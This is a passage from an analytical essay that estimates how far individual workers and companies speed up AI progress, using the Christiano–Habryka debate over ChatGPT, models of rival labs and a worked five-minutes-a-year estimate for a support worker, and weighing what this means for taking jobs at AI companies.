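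Christiano then corrected his own objection, because shares of variance add up to 100% but the sizes of the effects don't. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, that could come from 100 independent causes that each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100². So an effect of $10 billion for ChatGPT was not absurd on those grounds.

Habryka reached the figure by guessing that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, and that about half of that could vary from year to year. He attributed half of the variation to how well products did, which left $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT's share of that would have to be 8% to 20% to reach $10 billion.

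Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly, and said he would probably accept a rise of 2% to 5%. From there the two disagreed about time:

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment | 2% to 5% | The same, but each dollar speeds up the most advanced AI 3 to 5 times as much as other AI spending |
| Effect of the extra money | 1 to 2 weeks, or less than a week if it lasts only one year | Not given separately |
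| Effect of ChatGPT as a whole | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

Christiano guessed that progress would have slowed by 1 to 4 weeks if OpenAI had simply not released ChatGPT. Habryka also factored in a small chance that ChatGPT had drastically changed the race between companies.

A simple calculation supports the lower range for the effect of the money alone. If AI progress sped up in exact proportion to investment, 2% to 5% more investment for a year would bring progress forward by 1 to 2.6 weeks, or 3 to 13 weeks with Habryka's multiplier. Proportional returns are a generous assumption because extra spending runs into the bottlenecks and parallelisation penalties described earlier, so an estimate of 8 to 16 weeks depends heavily on the race or on several years of extra investment.

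Christiano's guess about himself was much smaller. He put himself among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI from 2017 to 2020, though not in the top ten. He guessed that he had sped progress up by "a few tenths of a percent" and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days. That is about 26 hours a year, or 27 times what an average researcher adds at the example company. He called the figures wild guesses, and he had an obvious interest in a low number.

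Some critics thought Christiano was contradicting himself. They argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, his work had neither helped safety nor done harm, and if they wouldn't have, he was to blame for the speedup. Christiano answered that nearly all work in science and engineering matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that this is true of its benefits as well as its harms. He also thought that holding RLHF back would have achieved less than it seemed, because companies would have underestimated their models for a while and then caught up faster.

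### What happened afterwards

Within days of the argument, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, faster than any earlier consumer application. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's effect by half.

In February Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, that insulted and threatened some users. Habryka took this as evidence for RLHF, because the writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft had trained the bot without it. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. The episode shows that a careless alternative to RLHF could fail in public, but leaves open whether a careful one would have.

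GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If Christiano was right that GPT-4 would have drawn investors' attention by itself, ChatGPT moved their reaction forward by at most 15 weeks. If that reaction made the whole field 10% to 25% faster, having it 15 weeks sooner brought progress forward by 1.5 to 3.75 weeks, which is close to Christiano's range. Habryka's lower figure of eight weeks would require the field to have sped up by more than half as soon as the public noticed chatbots, which isn't believable. His estimate therefore requires that GPT-4 would have drawn much less attention without ChatGPT before it. This is possible, since ChatGPT was free and GPT-4 at first was not. OpenAI may also have released GPT-4 sooner because ChatGPT had done so well.

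Other companies also adopted RLHF. Meta used it for Llama 2 in July 2023, but ChatGPT was already well known by then. DeepMind's Sparrow is better evidence, because DeepMind described this RLHF-trained chatbot in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out. But Sparrow wasn't independent of OpenAI, since one of the researchers behind it, Geoffrey Irving, had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models. Christiano was probably right that the method was coming, but these cases don't show how many months he and his colleagues saved.

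No one has measured the delay in weeks, and we can't infer it from the record of later models. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, a four-week delay would leave a model with about 11% less compute, and a 16-week delay with about 37% less. Individual models differ from the trend by more than that.

### Making a difference and being responsible

Someone who sped up a result by zero minutes may still be responsible for it. In an example from Parfit, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither made a difference, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself, and that the same reasoning applies to acts that together do good.

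Parfit limits the set to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, since otherwise any bystander could be added. This works for two shooters. It fails for the miners' lift if five people stand on the platform when four would do, because any two of them could have stopped the rescue by staying away, so there is no single smallest group. He acknowledged that such cases need a further principle. An AI developer with thousands of employees, which would hardly be affected by losing any one accountant, is a case of this kind.

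Shapley values ignore effort, intention and what people knew, although they look more like a measure of responsibility because they give each shooter half a death. In one of Sempere's examples, Peter hears of a good project and phones Anna, who then supplies all the money and work. If the project needed both the call and the work, Peter gets as much credit as Anna. Sempere therefore separates five uses of such numbers (coordinating, rewarding, punishing, creating incentives and attributing results) and warns that Shapley values are a poor guide to the social uses.

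A person can also have a large effect and bear little responsibility for it. If the lawyer who handles electricity permits falls ill and a data centre opens a week late, her absence has delayed the example company by more time than most of her colleagues save it in a year, but nobody would hold her responsible. An executive who knowingly decides to release a model, and has the authority to stop it, is responsible for the release even if the board would have replaced him with somebody who made the same decision a day later.

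## From one company's speed to the pace of the whole field

Every figure so far, gross or net, describes one company's progress, but speeding up one company doesn't always speed up the whole field. If a developer six months behind its rivals gains an hour, the gap shrinks by an hour and the best system in the world is unchanged.

### Leaders and followers

Suppose two companies are developing AI, and the field is as far along as whichever of them is ahead. When one company gains a minute, the field also gains a minute if that company is the leader, and otherwise stays where it was.

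Over a job that lasts several years, nobody can be sure which company will be ahead. Moving a company forward by one minute therefore moves the field forward, on average, by one minute times the chance that the company is in the lead. For one of three evenly matched companies, that is 20 seconds.

A gain can also reach the field through a rival that picks up some of it. If *p* is the chance that the company leads, and *k* is the share of its gain that passes to whichever rival is ahead when it doesn't, then

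field share = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *k*

If three companies are evenly matched and a quarter of each company's gains pass to the others, the field share is ⅓ + ⅔ × ¼, or one half. The share is about a tenth for a company that has a 5% chance of leading and whose rivals pick up 5% of its gains, and it is 1 for a leader that nobody can catch.

The formula overstates gains that come at a rival's expense. 80,000 Hours points out that AI companies compete for finite computing, talent and investment, so faster progress at one needn't mean faster progress at another. If a procurement manager finds a block of chips that an equally strong rival would otherwise have bought, the company gains but the field gains almost nothing. An IT technician who saves researchers' time takes nothing away from rivals, so the formula suits that job better than sales or procurement.

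### How gains spread

Rivals learn from each other through published research and leaks, and a competitor's success gives them a reason to hurry. When staff leave, they also take what they know with them. Seven people left OpenAI in 2021 to start Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main competitors.

Ideas may even spread before a company releases anything. Anthropic had a working version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One commenter on LessWrong put the probability at about 30% that OpenAI built ChatGPT largely because somebody there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. If this guess is right, Anthropic influenced OpenAI before releasing a product of its own.

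Copying a method doesn't help a company much if it lacks the computing power to use it. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of a company's algorithms and *T* is the computing power it uses for training. A company with *T* = 100 and *A* = 50 gains 2% if it copies a method that raises *A* to 51. A company with *T* = 40 and *A* = 50 gains nothing, because its algorithms are already better than its computing power can exploit. Real methods are less extreme, but the example suggests that a leader's ideas help its closest rivals most and small developers least.

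Rivals caught up within a year in three well-known cases. About a year after OpenAI released GPT-4, Anthropic released Claude 3, which it presented as slightly better. Eight months after ChatGPT came out, Meta released Llama 2, a model also trained with RLHF that anyone could download. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model in January 2025, let anyone download it, and described how it had trained it.

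These cases are weak evidence of how much the followers copied. Companies that never caught up are missing from the list, and some followers on it may have started before the leader's release. A steady lag of six months also doesn't determine *k*. If the follower copies everything, it gains the leader's extra minute six months later, and *k* is close to 1. If the follower does its own research at the same speed, *k* is close to zero.

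To tell them apart, we would need to see whether followers slow down when the leader stops. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026 was a small test of this, but 11 days is too short to show up in a rival's next model, and Anthropic had also paused some of its own training. So a quarter is a guess, and the public evidence doesn't rule out a tenth or a half.

### Does Anthropic speed up its rivals?

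A whole company's effect is easier to imagine than one worker's, and several people have tried to estimate Anthropic's.

Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023) listed a successful, careful AI company as something that could make AI less dangerous. In a comment from around mid-2023, a reader objected that such a company makes the AI race worse. The reader guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months over the previous nine months, mostly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner than it would have without a competitor. Without Anthropic, the reader thought, OpenAI could have waited longer before improving on ChatGPT, and then on a GPT-4 that couldn't run code or connect to other services.

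Karnofsky replied that releasing a product some months early is very different from reaching transformative AI that much earlier. He argued that if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, its research would have continued. The companies already working on such models had enough money to go at close to full speed, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it appeared. He conceded that ChatGPT had brought in some money and talent early, and guessed that investment depends partly on hype and partly on what the models can do. He also thought that a later ChatGPT would have delayed policymakers' interest in regulating AI, which might have offset part of the slowdown.

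The reader's figure looks too high. It would mean that one small company caused the field to make 12 to 14 months of progress in nine months. It is also about as large as the 12 to 24 weeks that Oliver Habryka eventually credited to ChatGPT as a whole, even though Anthropic could at most have changed when ChatGPT came out. Habryka's estimate was the high one in that dispute.

According to 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. But his main objection doesn't depend on trusting him, and a participant in the LessWrong discussion *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* raises it about a different release, asking where the time would come from if Claude 3 led OpenAI to release GPT-5 sooner. If GPT-4 had been ready in February 2023 and OpenAI had held it until Pi Day, 14 March, for fun, a competitor might have made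 OpenAI release it a month earlier, but the researchers would have done the same research that month either way.

Release pressure speeds up capabilities only if it changes what researchers do. Managers might move people from safety work to capabilities work, or outside developers might use an extra month with the model to build better tools around it. If the company instead skips a month of safety testing, it releases a more dangerous product sooner but doesn't necessarily finish the next model any earlier.

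The effect of one more competitor also depends on how many there already are. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Anthropic announces new SOTA Claude 3*, one participant argued that claiming to be slightly better than GPT-4 a year after its release was "hardly a major accelerant". Another agreed but thought that how people perceived the release was in many ways more important. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that he had worried a lot about such effects in mid-2022, but much less once ChatGPT had set off the race.

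A LessWrong moderator returned to the question after DeepSeek released its reasoning model, and concluded that Anthropic's research had shortened timelines "at least a little", though not by much. The moderator thought Anthropic had leaked few of its methods, and that its main effect was to put pressure on OpenAI as one of only two or three serious competitors. The moderator also thought that founding Anthropic had probably sped up AI significantly, but that this no longer bears on what the company should do now. The moderator was more worried that Anthropic's open pursuit of AI that improves itself would draw other companies and governments into the race.

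All these estimates depend on what Anthropic's employees would have done otherwise. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in late 2025, prefers the present AI industry to one without Anthropic, but warns that the comparison has to account for what its staff would be doing instead. Many of its researchers would presumably be at OpenAI or Google. The total amount of AI research might then be similar, and the company would mostly change how hard the others compete and how much of the research goes into safety.

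### Does a small push grow or fade?

The reader who estimated three to five months thought the final effect would be even larger, because better AI, more investment and more talent would each lead to more of the others. If that is right, five minutes from a support worker might eventually become hours.

Cunningham and colleagues' model can be used to follow one such loop, in which better algorithms produce a better AI model that helps find better algorithms. In their calibration, making algorithms 1% more efficient adds 0.065 points to an AI model's score on the Epoch index. If each point raises research productivity by 9%, research effort rises by 0.585%. They estimate that algorithms have improved about as fast as research effort has grown, so the extra effort eventually makes algorithms another 0.585% more efficient. The next round adds 0.34%, and the total gain, including the initial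 1%, approaches 2.4%.

So the gain more than doubles and then stops growing. At the 15% threshold, each round of gains would be as large as the one before, so the total would keep growing indefinitely.

Greenblatt's lower uplift figure in the Redwood Research post implies 3% per point. At that rate, each round is a fifth as large as the one before, and the original 1% grows to only 1.24%. But the loop may be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

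These rounds increase the gain in capability, but with staff and machines fixed they don't bring progress forward by any more time. They change how much capability a day of progress adds. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a day's lead means algorithms that are 0.3% more efficient. If it grows only 1.5-fold a year, a day's lead means 0.1%. In an August 2025 METR survey, the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an unusually good record) gave an 8% chance that growth in effective computing would triple by 2029, and the median expert gave 20%. If that happened, five minutes of progress would add three times as much capability as before.

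This supports Karnofsky, who couldn't see how bringing a series of events forward by three months could bring the outcome forward by more than three. In practice the lead usually shrinks, as it did for the engineer's computing trick, when staff and machines grow for reasons unrelated to the company's progress. But it doesn't shrink when the company's own progress causes the growth. For example, if a better model brings in revenue that buys machines, getting the model five minutes earlier also brings the machines forward by five minutes.

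The lead can grow if something happens on a fixed date. Suppose a government will freeze AI training for six months, starting at an unknown moment in the coming year. A company five minutes ahead has about one chance in 105,000 of finishing a model just before the freeze instead of just after it, which would gain it six months. On average this adds two and a half minutes to the original five.

The lead can also disappear. 80,000 Hours describes a "hardware overhang", in which algorithms advance slowly while the world keeps building chips. When the algorithms improve, a large stock of machines is ready to run them, and progress is very fast. If so, slowing down now makes later progress faster, and speeding up now brings forward some of that later progress.

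Bursts of progress can also stall if AI agents speed up only some steps of training and the other steps come to limit the overall pace. A support worker who saves time for people working on the faster steps then helps less and less.

### The support worker's five minutes

The support worker at the example company saved 100 researchers 0.5% of their time, which brought the company's progress forward by 48 minutes a year. Two more factors convert this to the field as a whole:

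48 minutes × 0.2 × 0.5 = 4.8 minutes, or about five minutes a year

The 0.2 is the share left after allowing for a replacement. It is close to the 19% calculated for a job with a short list of good candidates and matches the bottom of Benjamin Todd's range of 0.2 to 0.8. The 0.5 is the field share of one of three evenly matched companies.

The table shows low and high values for each factor. The last column gives the result when only that factor changes.

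| Factor | Low | Central | High | Minutes a year for the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' hours saved in a year | 160 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.8 to 9.6 |
| Labour exponent | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 2.2 to 6.1 |
| Share left after replacement | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 1.7 to 16 |
| Share that reaches the field | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 to 9.6 |

The low value for hours saved is based on pay, since 160 hours are worth about as much as the research computing that the worker's $500,000 would buy. The high value is the most that someone could save by taking over researchers' chores and doing them at the researchers' own speed. The low share after replacement comes from the office job with 300 qualified applicants, and the high share comes from the scarce specialist.

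The number of hours saved changes the result most, by a factor of about 12. The field share and the replacement each change it about tenfold, and replacement could raise it the most. The labour exponent, which economists and AI researchers argue about most, changes it less than threefold. So anyone refining the estimate for a particular job would learn more from asking what the researchers would do without this worker, and who else applied, than from settling how far labour can replace computing.

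The worker brings the field forward by about 1.5 seconds per year if every factor takes its low value, and by an hour and 21 minutes per year if every factor takes its high value. Both results are very unlikely, because four independent guesses would all have to be wrong in the same direction.

A more useful range comes from treating each factor's uncertainty as proportional, so that the factor is as likely to be double the middle value of its range as half that value. If each range in the table has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the result has a 90% chance of being between about 10 seconds and 12 minutes. The median is about a minute and a half, and the mean is a little over three minutes. The median is lower than the central estimate because the central values for hours saved, the exponent and the field share are all towards the top of their ranges. The mean is higher than the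 median because a few high results raise it more than the low ones lower it.

Dividing a whole company's effect by its headcount gives a rough check on estimates for a single worker. Suppose that without the example company, the field would fall two weeks further behind each year. Divided among 5,000 employees, that is about four minutes per employee per year. If the company's effect were three months instead, it would be about 26 minutes. Both figures are averages that include researchers and executives, so one more support worker would add less.

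The estimate doesn't cover harm to the company's rivals or work that slows progress. For a compliance officer whose rules take time from researchers, the same calculation applies with a minus sign.

### The few who sway large decisions

The same kind of skew exists between jobs. If each of the example company's 3,000 non-research workers brought the field forward by a minute and a half a year, together they would bring it forward by 75 hours. Christiano's figure for the release of ChatGPT is one to four weeks, or 168 to 672 hours. An employee whose advice settled a decision like that would have had more effect than all 3,000 workers in a year.

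One such person at the company every five years would add 0.7 to 2.7 minutes a year to the average per worker. That could nearly triple the average, although almost everybody's contribution would be unchanged. An average over all non-research staff is therefore a poor guide to any one job.

Few people settle a large decision alone, but a small influence on one can still matter. If a communications adviser raises the chance of such a release by two percentage points, the expected effect is between three and 13 hours, at least 40 times the support worker's five minutes. The effect is smaller if a replacement would have given the same advice.

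An office manager almost never gets one of these opportunities, while a lawyer, a head of finance, a policy adviser or an assistant who decides which memos reach the chief executive may get one every few years. The opportunities can be to speed up AI or to slow it down. A lawyer whose warning persuades executives to pause training for two weeks slows the company by more than she could speed it up in decades of routine work. Nobody knows whether such decisions speed up AI more often than they slow it down, so even the sign of the average effect across all non-research jobs is less certain than the sign for a typical job.

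### What people conclude about taking the job

Carlsmith assumes, as a first approximation, that an employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing. On this view, whether to take the job depends mainly on whether the company does more good than harm. But he thinks a person's own work can outweigh the company's general direction, as when somebody does safety research at a company that is harmful overall. He treats whether it is morally permissible to work there as a separate question.

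The approximation fits a support worker better than a researcher, because a support worker seldom chooses how the saved time is used. If 10 of the 100 researchers work on safety, about a tenth of the saved hours go to safety. The worker can change that only by moving to a different team.

In the August 2024 version of its advice, 80,000 Hours judges jobs case by case. It recommends avoiding non-research work in business, product, marketing, design, communications, fundraising, human resources, sales and operations unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders and structures enough to feel very good about helping it succeed. It makes exceptions for jobs that aim directly at preventing catastrophes. For example, it guesses that protecting powerful models from theft is useful at any company, while the value of communications work depends on how responsible the company is.

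The advice depends on the direction of a job's effect and hardly at all on its size. That is reasonable for somebody choosing between two equally good jobs, since even a five-minute effect can decide between them. It is less helpful for somebody who would give up a lot by refusing the job, because then it matters whether the harmful effect amounts to seconds or hours.

Others think the effect is too small to matter. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours notes that around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person increases the total by 1/6,000. The adviser thought that what a safety-minded person could learn by working on capabilities probably mattered much more than that, but that the argument doesn't apply to big actors such as major labs or funders.

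A 1/6,000 share of a year's progress is equivalent to 88 minutes, and one more researcher adds less than that because of the parallelisation penalty. A small speedup can still matter. Suppose 5,000 people are working on making AI safe. If dangerous systems arrive five minutes sooner, each person has five minutes less to do that work, which is about 417 hours in total, or a fifth of one person's working year.

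That gives a way to compare the job with its alternatives. If the support worker would otherwise do useful safety work full-time, the safety work they give up by taking the job is about five times what is lost by speeding up AI. If they would otherwise do the same job at a bank, the only loss is the fifth of a year from speeding up AI, and a donation that pays for more than a fifth of a safety researcher's time would outweigh it. The comparison leaves out any benefit of having better AI sooner, and any harm that extra safety work wouldn't have prevented.

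80,000 Hours is wary of this kind of trade because people can use it to justify work they shouldn't do, but it doesn't say such a trade is always wrong. Others think nobody should help speed up AI while there is no plan to make it safe. They would rule out a job that brings AI forward by ten seconds a year as firmly as one that brings it forward by an hour.
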